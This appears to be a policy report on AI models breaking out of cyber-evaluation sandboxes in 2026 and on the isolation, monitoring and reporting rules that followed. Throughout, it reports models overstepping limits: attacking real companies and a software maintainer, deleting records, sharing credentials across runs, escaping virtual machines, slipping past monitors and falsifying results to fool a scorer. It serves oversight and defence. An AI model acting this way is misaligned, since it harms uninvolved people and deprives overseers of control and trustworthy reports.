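Safety training also teaches a model to respect limits, and evaluators may not need to remove that restraint. OpenAI surrounded the hardest ExploitGym tasks with decoys to see whether a model would attack the security infrastructure around the test instead of its target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI doesn't say how many, so the result shows only that a model can be strong at hacking and still respect limits.

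Astra showed less restraint in other tests. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites independent tests that found violations of scope, and in AISI's simulations Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. Evaluators therefore can't rely on its training alone, but they do have reason to be careful with helpful-only models, which may lose this restraint along with the refusals.

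### Instructions about scope

A statement of scope leaves the model free to attack its assigned target as hard as it can. It should lower a score only if the model was earning points by going outside that target, and those points were poor evidence of the ability being tested.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. With the production version of Codex and its system prompt, which encourages the model to stay within bounds, this behavior could fall to less than 1% of its rate under the short, generic prompts that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

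That figure is relative, and OpenAI has not published the baseline. It calls the experiments preliminary. It also changed the harness and the prompt together, so outsiders can't tell how much the new prompt contributed. Most importantly for evaluators, OpenAI doesn't report whether the model solved as many tasks as before.

The wording of a warning probably matters a good deal. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported failures of AI agents offline, each with a matched copy that lacked only the supposed cause. Five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the cause present and in at most 1% of runs without it. The researchers then added a warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would wipe the live database. This reduced harm for all five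 models, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 harm fell to 2%. Restating a rule left most of the harm in place, as did a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard.

Those failures mostly happened in everyday work, where the agents had overlooked something. Mythos 5 had noticed the signs that its target was real and explained them away, so a warning might have helped it less. Evaluators also can't warn about a fault they don't know of, such as the open connection at Irregular. But they can always tell the model that real people and companies exist outside the exercise, and describe what an attack would do to them.

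A list of targets isn't enough if the model has an internet connection for some other purpose. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt in July named the simulated networks the agents were supposed to attack but included no rules for using the internet.

### What the monitors would have caught

A real-time monitor that stops a run only when the model leaves its permitted systems should not affect an attack inside those systems. False alarms could still lower the score. Counting stopped runs as failures could also lower it, because a model stopped in the third hour might have found the flag legitimately in the tenth. Evaluators can report stopped runs separately instead.

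After the incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI each checked whether their own tools would have stopped them. Anthropic tested its classifiers and two other tools on the same three cases. One of these, Claude Code's auto mode, reviews each action before the agent carries it out and can deny it. The other, a monitor, reads transcripts afterward, including the model's reasoning.

| Tool | Mythos 5 (malicious package) | Internal research model (9,000 targets scanned) | Opus 4.7 (company with the same name) |
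|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers: turns flagged | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |
| Auto mode: actions denied | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| Transcript monitor: actions flagged | about 1% | incident flagged, but only because the model wrote about the harm | about 50% |
| Transcript monitor without the model's reasoning | about 50% | none | not reported |

Anthropic concludes that the classifiers would have blocked all three attacks and that auto mode would have blocked two. It uses neither in hacking tests because they flag too much. Auto mode's poor result on the internal research model shows how hard it is to make such a tool less strict. Auto mode is instructed to leave intended capture-the-flag activity alone, and Anthropic thinks this attack looked unusually like an ordinary exercise. As with Irregular's logs, the address a model connects to is a better guide than how aggressive its actions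 look.

Anthropic's new live monitors follow this principle more closely. They check whether a model is probing its sandbox or has unexpectedly reached the internet, and they block the action before it runs. Anthropic says the monitors reliably catch the behavior seen in its incidents, though it gives no percentage. The company has restarted its hacking tests with the monitors on, so it evidently believes the tests can still measure enough of the model's ability.

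The transcript monitor did much better on the Mythos 5 attack when its input left out the model's misleading reasoning. Reasoning can still help a monitor, because in the internal research model's case only the reasoning revealed the attack. Evaluators could apply the monitor to each run twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and have a person review any run that either version flags.

OpenAI reports its results in less detail. Its auto-review feature has a second model check actions that need elevated permissions. In preliminary experiments, this feature would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI also believes that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident.

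Each company tested its own tools on its own incidents, after learning what had gone wrong. Anthropic had built its live monitors for this kind of failure, so it would have been surprising if they had missed it. Replaying a record also shows only whether a tool would have flagged a known action, not what the model would have done next. Anthropic briefly tested this by restarting runs after auto mode had denied an action. Opus 4.7 generally left the real target alone. Mythos 5 often tried to get around the block, but only with fairly simple changes.

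Anthropic's findings are somewhat more credible than OpenAI's because they include failures. But neither company has published how often its tools would interrupt a model that was doing nothing wrong, and an evaluator needs that number to decide whether a monitor can stay on. There is little outside evidence. In the replications by Wang, Alam and colleagues, the five models caused no harm when a user had to confirm actions or when software tracked where data went. Checks that matched the text of an action worked less well because rephrased attacks got through. Nobody could confirm every step of thousands of 30-hour runs, so tracking data looks more practical for evaluators.

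### Limits on the network and on running time

Cutting off the internet can hide ability if a model needs outside tools or information, but evaluators may overestimate how often it does. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), a study of AI agents working on a standard class of logic problems, restricted internet access after early trials but stopped short of full isolation so that the agents could install software. None of them tried to, so that access was unnecessary. Hacking may require more outside software than logic problems do, but evaluators can check this by looking at what models downloaded in past runs.

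Internet access can also make a model look more capable than it is. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to answer questions through online research but found the test dataset in a public repository and copied the answers. The paper also notes that in many evaluations, tool-use errors account for half or more of the failed tasks. An evaluator worried about underestimating a model might therefore gain more by repairing the harness than by connecting the model to the internet.

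The evidence on running time is much stronger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's individual hacking tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and that none finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million. AISI also estimates that the strongest models can complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and roughly 14 hours when given 50 million.

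A tight token budget leads evaluators to underestimate models most on the longest tasks, which are usually the ones that matter most for judging danger. The tokens a model needs grow with the time a person would need, so the budget runs out on these tasks first. Newer models also make better use of extra tokens, so evaluators who keep the small budget will underestimate progress as well. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

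In an earlier study of two cyber ranges, AISI found performance gains of up to 59% when it raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million, with no sign of leveling off. It still caps the budget at 2.5 million tokens for some comparisons. AISI says that without a cap, the best models solve so many of the shorter tasks that it can't calculate how long a task they can handle. A cap is reasonable for comparing models over time, but a capped test can't establish the most that a model can do.

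Measuring ability and preventing harm conflict most directly over how long the model is allowed to run. Mythos 5 published its package only after about 1,400 actions, so a limit of a few hundred would have prevented that attack but also hidden much of what the model could do. If evaluators need long runs, the network restrictions and monitors have to remain effective for longer.

### Rare behavior in thousands of runs

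Even a very small chance of going out of scope becomes a serious risk over many runs. If a model goes out of scope in a share *p* of its runs, it stays in scope in all of *n* independent runs with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one incident is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in 10,000, that chance is 9.5% over 1,000 runs, 63% over 10,000 and 95% over 30,000.

Anthropic says that evaluators run hacking tests many thousands of times, so batches of this size are realistic. To keep the chance of any incident in 10,000 runs below 5%, *p* would have to be less than about one in 195,000. Evaluators couldn't confirm a rate that low by watching the model behave well, because 95% confidence would require nearly 600,000 runs in a row without an incident.

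The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's reduction to under 1% of the baseline. If the baseline were 56%, the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol went for the decoys in OpenAI's other test, a hundredfold reduction would still leave five to six attempts in every 1,000 runs. Good instructions help, but a sealed network is still necessary.

At AISI, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. At that rate, the chance of at least one incident in 12 runs is 64%. But the average describes none of the seven models well. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs, about 21%, which makes the chance of at least one incident in three runs slightly better than even. Five models never went out of scope, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model that goes out of scope in 10% of its runs would still have a 39% chance of completing nine runs without an incident.

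Anthropic's far lower figure of 6 runs in 141,006, or about 0.004%, isn't comparable with AISI's. All of AISI's 122 runs had a working internet connection, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which it thought Claude could have obtained one. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) accurately calls these runs "potentially Internet-capable." Anthropic hasn't said how many had an open path to the internet. If 1,000 did, for instance, the rate among them would be 0.6%, about 140 times higher.

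The two organizations also counted different things. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude broke into a real organization, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action, even one with no effect, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's attempt to make a server in the test reachable from the internet. Anthropic's total might have been higher by AISI's standard. That total also excludes the fourth incident, which Anthropic found later.

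The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but agents at AISI and OpenAI passed accounts and logins from one run to another. This means *p* is not fixed, because each agent that finds a way out can make it easier for the next. Seeing what other agents do can have a similar effect. One of OpenAI's agents justified continuing by citing what its peers were doing.

If agents share information only after one has broken out, the formula still gives the right chance of a first incident, but it badly underestimates how many will follow. If they help each other beforehand, as they did through the package mirror, the first incident becomes more likely too. A shared fault, such as Irregular's open connection, can instead produce several incidents in an exercise that has it, as when Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs, while exercises without the fault may produce none.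 A long series of clean runs may therefore mean only that the evaluator has not used the faulty exercise yet.

### Realism and the people outside the test

The case for internet access is that real attackers have it. Irregular made this argument after its own incidents, writing that without controlled access "threat scenarios lose fidelity," as quoted in CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. In a closed network, a model can't look up a newly published flaw, fetch a tool or use leaked passwords. If the test understates what the model can do, the developer may release the model with safeguards that are too weak, which could harm far more people than any test.

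This argument is serious because a test that is too restricted also puts outsiders at risk, though at a later point. But evaluators can copy much of what a model gets from the internet into the test beforehand. Zero Energy revealed enough ability offline to support OpenAI's highest risk rating. Developers can also allow for what a closed test leaves out by choosing stronger protections than the score alone would require.

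Copies are a poor substitute when the ability depends on how real people react, such as deceiving a software maintainer. A test with simulated people may overestimate or underestimate the model's ability. Instead of allowing an open connection, evaluators could recruit volunteers and companies that agree to be targets. Volunteers who expect an attack may be more suspicious than usual, which would make the model look weaker. This matters much less for attacks on software, since the owner's permission doesn't make a server harder to break into.

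The case for restriction is that a test can affect people outside it who have no say in it. Neither the companies that Claude entered through Irregular's exercises nor the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had agreed to be targets, and they could not prepare for the test or withdraw from it. Willison was most surprised that AISI had run its agents without any network sandboxing. With the classifiers off as well, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets.

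Some of the attacks in AISI's test failed only narrowly, and at Irregular, Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records. These incidents weaken the argument that open access has done little harm so far. Defenders of open access can also argue that accurate tests protect the public, including the people affected, but that doesn't explain why these particular people should bear the risk, especially when a volunteer or a copy would have worked.

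A stronger objection is that restriction can't guarantee the safety of outsiders either. OpenAI's containers had no direct internet access, and its agents still reached Hugging Face. Any test of a sufficiently capable model therefore poses some risk to people who haven't agreed to it, and requiring everyone's consent would rule out such tests. The most evaluators can reasonably owe outsiders is to keep that risk as low as the purpose of the test allows. An evaluator who knows that one run in 10,000 goes out of scope, and who plans 10,000 runs with an open connection, should expect that the runs will probably affect an outsider, and it would be hard to call that an accident.

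Anthropic has asked the field to discuss how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. To inform that discussion, evaluators would need to run the same model on the same tasks with and without internet access and publish both scores. None of the organizations in the 2026 incidents appears to have done so. To avoid involving strangers in the connected tests, evaluators could limit access to approved download sites and to targets whose owners have agreed.

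## New isolation and monitoring rules at laboratories and evaluators

In August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI each published new rules for running models without cyber classifiers. All three now allow an internet connection only where the work needs one, and all three call for monitors that can act during a run. Their emphasis differs because different things had gone wrong. Anthropic's models had reached the internet from another company's test environment, so Anthropic wrote requirements for its partners. OpenAI began rebuilding its research infrastructure after its own sandbox failed. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, so it changed how it decides when to do that. The new rules would probably have interrupted most of the 2026 incidents. But on September 20, about a month after OpenAI first described its stronger controls, a model it was training got onto the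 internet again.

### What "no internet access" has to cover

A machine with no internet connection of its own can still reach the internet through something it depends on. OpenAI calls this "transitive" access and now bars high-risk workloads from both this and direct connections. To confirm that a test is offline, an evaluator has to check every dependency, and most of them failed in at least one case in 2026.

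Direct connections are the easiest to check. Anthropic asks its partners to verify the network configuration before every evaluation, and the first such check would have caught the setup error at Irregular. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, chief executive Dan Lahav said in November that the company had not configured the isolation controls for the tests in question and had fixed this the same day.

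Shared services are harder to secure because test machines rely on them to handle logins, store logs or look up web addresses, and a model that takes over a service gains that service's access. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that its sandboxes can still reach. It is also adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network rules, since an agent with administrator rights could otherwise open a new route for itself.

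OpenAI removed the package mirror after July, but it still lets some high-risk workloads use a service that supplies cached internet content. It lets other research workloads get live pages through the service case by case. Access to this service needs closer monitoring than the rest of the design because OpenAI's agents used an earlier web cache to write to Hugging Face in May.

Credentials can make an otherwise harmless connection dangerous. Mythos 5 got online from Irregular's environment with credentials it found inside the exercise. *Securing AI testing environments*, published on November 12, 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity advice agency, recommends narrow permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. If credentials expire when a run ends, agents in the next run cannot use them.

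The model being tested usually runs on the developer's servers, so Anthropic permits one outside connection from the test environment, to the model's API (the interface through which programs call it). Anthropic also wants evaluators to keep the API keys outside the test environment. A model that found a key could call another copy of itself, and the run's monitor would not detect the call. Evaluators can avoid even this connection by running the program that calls the model outside the test environment, which AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) allows.

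In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026), cybersecurity experts went further and suggested that the models most capable of hacking may need air-gapped environments, which have no link to any other network. A developer could build one around its own servers, but an outside evaluator would have to work at the developer's site or receive a copy of the model's weights. Most developers would consider sharing the weights a greater risk than the one the air gap removed.

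### What each organization changed

Anthropic admits it had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Its requirements apply to every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and it says it also follows them internally.

The most demanding requirement is an escape test. Before a round of runs, the partner has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to break out. People supervise closely, the internet is off, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. The model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This test is useful because the model is likely to notice the same weaknesses later, when nobody has asked it to look. Passing is limited evidence of security, because a model might find nothing in one attempt and something in the thousandth. Anthropic therefore wants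 partners to carry out the test at length.

Anthropic also now wants partners to tell the model in the prompt that it should not access the internet, rather than that it has no access. If the network is misconfigured, telling the model that it has no access would be false and would give it a reason to think that the real websites it sees are simulated. An instruction not to access the internet would still apply. The prompt must also list the targets and the permitted actions.

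OpenAI's plan assumes that any single part may fail. High-risk code has to run in virtual machines, which isolate it better than containers do. An expert told The Stack that containers on one computer share its kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a model out. Each virtual machine has its own kernel. OpenAI also places independent network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster, and a model would have to get past both.

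Virtual machines alone would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents escaped through the mirror. They also made no difference at AISI, where internet access was open.

AISI now requires the evaluation team to justify internet access each time. That requirement alone would not have been enough in July, because a reviewer who accepted the need to download tools would have approved the same open connection. GitHub is a common source of tools, so even with a short list of approved sites, AISI would have to let agents read from a site without posting to it. AISI is building finer network controls into its ranges, which should make this possible.

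AISI's sandboxing guidelines recommend fitting the sandbox to the design of each evaluation. After the incident, AISI added that evaluators should assume a capable model may try to go beyond its assigned task, and should limit in advance how far it could get. On October 1, AISI reported that it had made the promised changes with support from the NCSC, and that more work would follow this first phase.

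The table compares the main measures with the incidents. The last column is a judgment about what would probably have happened, since nobody has rerun the original tests under the new rules.

| Measure | Published by | Protects against | 2026 case it would probably have interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access only when justified | Anthropic, OpenAI, AISI | Needless contact with outsiders | Attack on a GitHub project during AISI's test |
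| Network check before each evaluation | Anthropic | Open paths | Break-ins from Irregular's environments |
| Two independent network layers | OpenAI | One wrong or missing setting | Break-ins from Irregular's environments |
| Hardened or removed supporting services | OpenAI | Indirect routes to the internet | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| Virtual machines | OpenAI | A model taking over the host computer | None on its own |
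| Solvable tasks | Anthropic, AISI | Models looking for help outside the task | Possibly the ExploitGym agents' first search for a way out |
| Scope written as instructions | Anthropic | Models assuming they have permission | Opus 4.7's attack on a company with the target's name |
| Live monitor that can end a run | Anthropic, OpenAI, AISI | Misbehavior that the other measures miss | Three days of unnoticed activity at AISI |
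| Rapid shutdown of all related runs | OpenAI | Slow human response | Theft of secrets from OpenAI's own network on July 19 |

The network measures would have helped the most, since they apply to all the break-ins at outside companies. The Australian Signals Directorate cautions against relying only on prompts or on safeguards built into the model.

### Monitors and the authority to stop a run

Anthropic and OpenAI both want to catch misbehavior during a run, but they differ on who or what ends the run. Anthropic's classifier blocks the action, then ends the task, then alerts a person. Its partners need a monitor that follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. The monitor must also be given the scope of the exercise.

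OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system with several stages. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more compute. The investigators review the model's actions and reasoning over the whole run. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

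That last rule may be OpenAI's most important change. On June 27, responders correctly traced an alert to the ExploitGym run and let the run continue. Under the new rule, they would have needed proof that the alert was false to let the run continue, but they had proof that it was real.

Half an hour is short compared with the five and a half hours that passed on July 19, but a model can take many actions in that time, and Mythos 5 reached the internet within about 30. Anthropic's automatic block is the better design for a first unexpected connection, since there is rarely a good reason for one in a sealed test. Human judgment is more useful for behavior that might be part of the exercise.

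Monitoring a model during training creates a problem that monitoring it during tests does not. If the model receives less reward whenever the monitor flags it, training can teach it to evade the monitor instead of stopping the flagged behavior. Anthropic says it modified the classifier it uses in training environments to avoid creating this incentive, but it does not explain how it did so or how it would tell whether the change had worked.

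In September, after OpenAI had introduced its new arrangements, a misconfiguration in the system that looks up web addresses gave a research model limited access to the live internet during a training run. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but the run continued until about two and a half hours after the first unauthorized connection, according to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported at the time that the automatic shutdown had failed.

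Under OpenAI's own targets, staff should have received an alert within 30 minutes of detection and paused the run within another 30, so the run should have ended after about 75 minutes at most, half the time it took. Detection had improved a great deal since July, when OpenAI needed more than a week to notice that its agents were online, but its ability to stop a run had improved less. Under the Australian guidance, evaluators should test their emergency shutdown procedures, and this incident is a good argument for doing so regularly, with a real run.

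### What OpenAI's agents found in the new defenses

OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models after the September incident and had teams of its strongest agents attack its containment. It published the results on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, along with a revised design based on offline environments.

The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens and found many weaknesses. In several experiments they escaped from the virtual machines and ran code on the host computers. DIGIT reports that the agents also found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service that offered limited internet connectivity. They also passed information between virtual machines that OpenAI had isolated from one another, though most of these channels were slow and hard to use.

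These agents had instructions to find weaknesses, and some also had source code and technical documents. An agent on an ordinary hacking task would probably find fewer. But the agents in July found unknown flaws in the mirror without such help, so the difference may be in how much time and effort the search takes.

The results support OpenAI's decision to use several independent layers, but they also reduce the confidence warranted in each layer, including the virtual machines at the center of its August plan. Some of the flaws were in Kata Containers, gVisor and Docker, which are widely available open-source isolation programs. OpenAI worked with their maintainers to address these flaws, which helps every evaluator that uses the same software. An evaluator that has followed all the published advice but has not yet installed the updates may still be running a sandbox that a strong model can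 escape.

The findings on the remaining services matter most for deciding where evaluators should spend their effort. OpenAI had kept those services because some work needed them, and had already tried to harden them. Removing a connection is evidently more reliable than guarding it, so a test that can run on copied files should not have access to even a restricted service.

### Cost and false alarms

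OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the computing power used to run the models), though this varies widely between workloads. Security has also delayed its work. As of August 18, it had paused one kind of training on its upcoming models for two weeks, its largest planned training run was on hold, and many workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments.

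A large developer can handle such burdens more easily than a small evaluator. Anthropic now wants partners to run a long escape test and confirm that tasks are solvable before they begin. That is hard to fit into the two or three days Irregular usually has for a round of tests, so developers who adopt these requirements will have to give evaluators more time or accept fewer tests.

In April, months before the incidents became public, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and retired shared internal services. OpenAI took both steps only after July. But Anthropic's effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. For most tests, Anthropic was reviewing only a sample of the transcripts, and only after the tests ended.

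Anthropic's later search of its internal tests also found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of. None of these faults led to a compromise outside the sandbox, but they suggest that configuration errors are common enough to justify a check before every evaluation, even at a company with plenty of security staff.

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, a false alarm stops a run unless staff can quickly dismiss it. Hacking tests produce many false alarms, and people under pressure to keep work moving may start to dismiss alerts too readily. Something similar has happened at Anthropic, where automated monitors flagged faulty training environments and human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings as false positives, so the faulty environments stayed in training longer.

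Nobody yet knows how well live monitors will work against stronger models. AISI, which is building its own monitors, wrote in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Some of the most useful techniques could also become less effective as AI develops. This uncertainty is a reason to treat a monitor as a backup for a sealed network and to be wary of using it to justify an open one.

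### Exceptions for tests that need the internet

All three sets of rules allow such a justification. Anthropic will discuss with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. This is the right question, but Anthropic doesn't say how reliable this must be, and AISI hasn't published a threshold for its own decisions either. An evaluator could measure this reliability by first running the exercise offline, with imitation websites outside the scope, and counting how often the monitor stops the model in time.

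Irregular wants to keep some internet access so that tests stay realistic, and Lahav has argued for this publicly, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). The company has a commercial interest in elaborate, realistic tests. In the same article, Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, was more fatalistic, saying "the damage is done," though this is true only of the past incidents.

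Irregular is also adding more layers of defense, having people review far more of what models do, and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. In August it promised a white paper on best practice that would cover internet access. Google and Meta used Irregular too, so the security of their tests depends partly on these changes. METR's published changes mostly concern outside attackers, but Anthropic's requirements would also apply to METR if it ran hacking tests on an unreleased Claude model with reduced safeguards.

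### Who checks that anyone complies

Almost all the evidence that these rules are followed comes from the organizations themselves. Anthropic asked its partners to commit to the practices and resumed outside testing with those practices in place, but it does not describe any inspection or penalty. OpenAI's changes are subject to review by its internal Safety Advisory Group and by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is more independent than the company's managers but is still part of the same organization. AISI had help from the NCSC, a separate authority with expertise in the field, but both belong to the British government.

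The guidance from public bodies doesn't fill this gap. The Australian document advises organizations that test AI, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

Irregular's conduct after the incidents shows why a partner's assurance may not be enough. In early August the company declined to say whether the fault had affected any clients beyond Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's case became public six weeks later. Irregular may have owed its clients confidentiality, but outsiders had no way to find out how widespread the problem was.

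*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) treats the four developers' cases more as a failure of supplier management than as evidence of what the models can do. This fits the cause, though it does little to explain why some models carried on after recognizing a real target. Companies in other industries usually inspect a supplier's work as well as agreeing on terms. Anthropic could do the same by asking each partner for the result of its network check and the record of its escape test before granting access to a model. This would take little effort and reveal nothing about the partner's other clients.

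## Who should set security standards for test environments

A developer can require the evaluators it hires to prove that their test environments are isolated, but almost no one can require the same of the developer. As of early December 2026, the American and Australian guidance on test environments is voluntary. State and European laws require developers to report some serious incidents, but the break-ins of 2026 fit the legal definitions poorly, and third-party evaluators have no such duty.

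No single body has all the expertise, independence, international reach and authority needed to set security standards for test environments. Government institutes are best placed to write the technical rules. Legislators would have to make the most important ones compulsory, and developers could apply the rules to evaluators in other countries by contract.

### What binds evaluators now

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its model has broken out of a test, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). A planned federal rule on reporting cyber incidents is unlikely to change this, because it concerns operators of critical infrastructure. The rule's details were still uncertain in late September (Poireault, 2026, *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*). That leaves state laws, EU law and voluntary guidance.

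| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Covers tests before release | Covers outside evaluators | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Only incidents that meet a narrow definition | No | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | Take effect at the start of 2027 | Essentially the same definition | No | Within 72 hours |
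| EU AI Act | In force | Disputed | No | "Without undue delay" |
| US federal guidance of October 2026 | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | Recommends telling victims, the government and the public |

The three states require reports of "critical safety incidents." *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four kinds involve actual harm. The highest threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

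Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, wrote more categorically that the break-in would not have triggered reporting in any of the three states. Arnold and Llerena's more cautious view has held up better. In July, public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to deceive OpenAI itself, although Hugging Face had described decoy activity meant to hide the attack on its systems. Outside investigators have since found that agents falsified command results to fool their test's scorer, which comes close to the deception the laws describe. However, the laws' condition about catastrophic risk is still hard to meet.

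The other cases fit the definition even less well. The models at Irregular had an open internet connection, so they did not need to deceive anyone to get out. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer, not Anthropic, and the controls around it belonged to AISI. A definition that requires a model to deceive its developer will exclude much of the harm that begins at an outside evaluator.

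In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to their regulator, the AI Office. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, and the AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. Fischer and Presta note that the legal definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, and that the break-in arguably involved none of these. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches also count, but its guidance isn't binding. The investigation suggests that the AI Office thinks its authority extends to a developer's internal tests.

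The most detailed official advice is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US standards agency NIST and two federal security agencies, NSA and CISA. "Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for advanced AI. The advice is for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, including companies like Irregular. According to gHale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), it is intended especially for work with unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

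Several of the practices correspond to failures from the summer. The agencies advise using infrastructure only once where possible and limiting communication between agents to intended channels. OpenAI's package mirror did not meet either recommendation, since it persisted between runs and agents used it to post messages to each other. The agencies also recommend a strict list of approved network addresses, which AISI did not have in July. They tell evaluators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities."

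The guidance introduces the term "control incident" for a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises the limits on its task or human oversight of it. The action counts even if it affects nobody outside the organization. One example is exploiting a human configuration error, so evaluators aren't excused when an agent gets through a gap they left by mistake.

The word "uninstructed" could still cause arguments. Opus 4.7 was instructed to attack a company with a certain name and attacked a real company with that name, so an evaluator might say that the model followed its instructions. The definition also covers implicit limits, which probably answers that argument, but Google has already said that Gemini "acted appropriately" in a test where it entered three companies.

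The agencies left a severity scale for incidents to future work. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has already rated three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 on its own scale for loss of control, in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). An official scale would let legislators tie reporting deadlines to severity, which should work better than tying them to a list of specific harms.

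### What governments have done since July

The first response in Congress, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, was a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). This would not have helped Hugging Face, because nobody knew which model to shut down until about a week after the attack had ended, when OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible.

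A House bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler is more relevant because it would create security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Neither bill appears to have become law by early December, and any bill that Congress has not passed will lapse when a new Congress begins in January.

The White House first sought an agreement with the companies. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). No third-party evaluator signed it, so it can affect evaluators only through their clients.

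In October the White House took a firmer line after Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by models under test. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Security standards limited to hacking tests might not have covered this incident, because the model did not break into anything. But the test setup had familiar faults, including a broken task and access to a real website.

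The administration's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. It put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a process for this, but no federal statute clearly requires developers to report incidents.

*How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) argues that the government should examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. That is a better starting point than a power to shut down a single model, because the same kind of network fault affected four developers at Irregular.

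### Who could write the rules

Developers already set rules for evaluators by contract, and they can enforce them quickly by withholding a model, as Anthropic did with AISI. Contracts also work across borders. Their main weakness is a lack of independence, because a developer could use its security rules to exclude an evaluator that criticizes its model. An evaluator with several clients might also have to follow different rules for each. And a contract with an outside evaluator doesn't secure the developer's own sandbox, where the attack on Hugging Face began.

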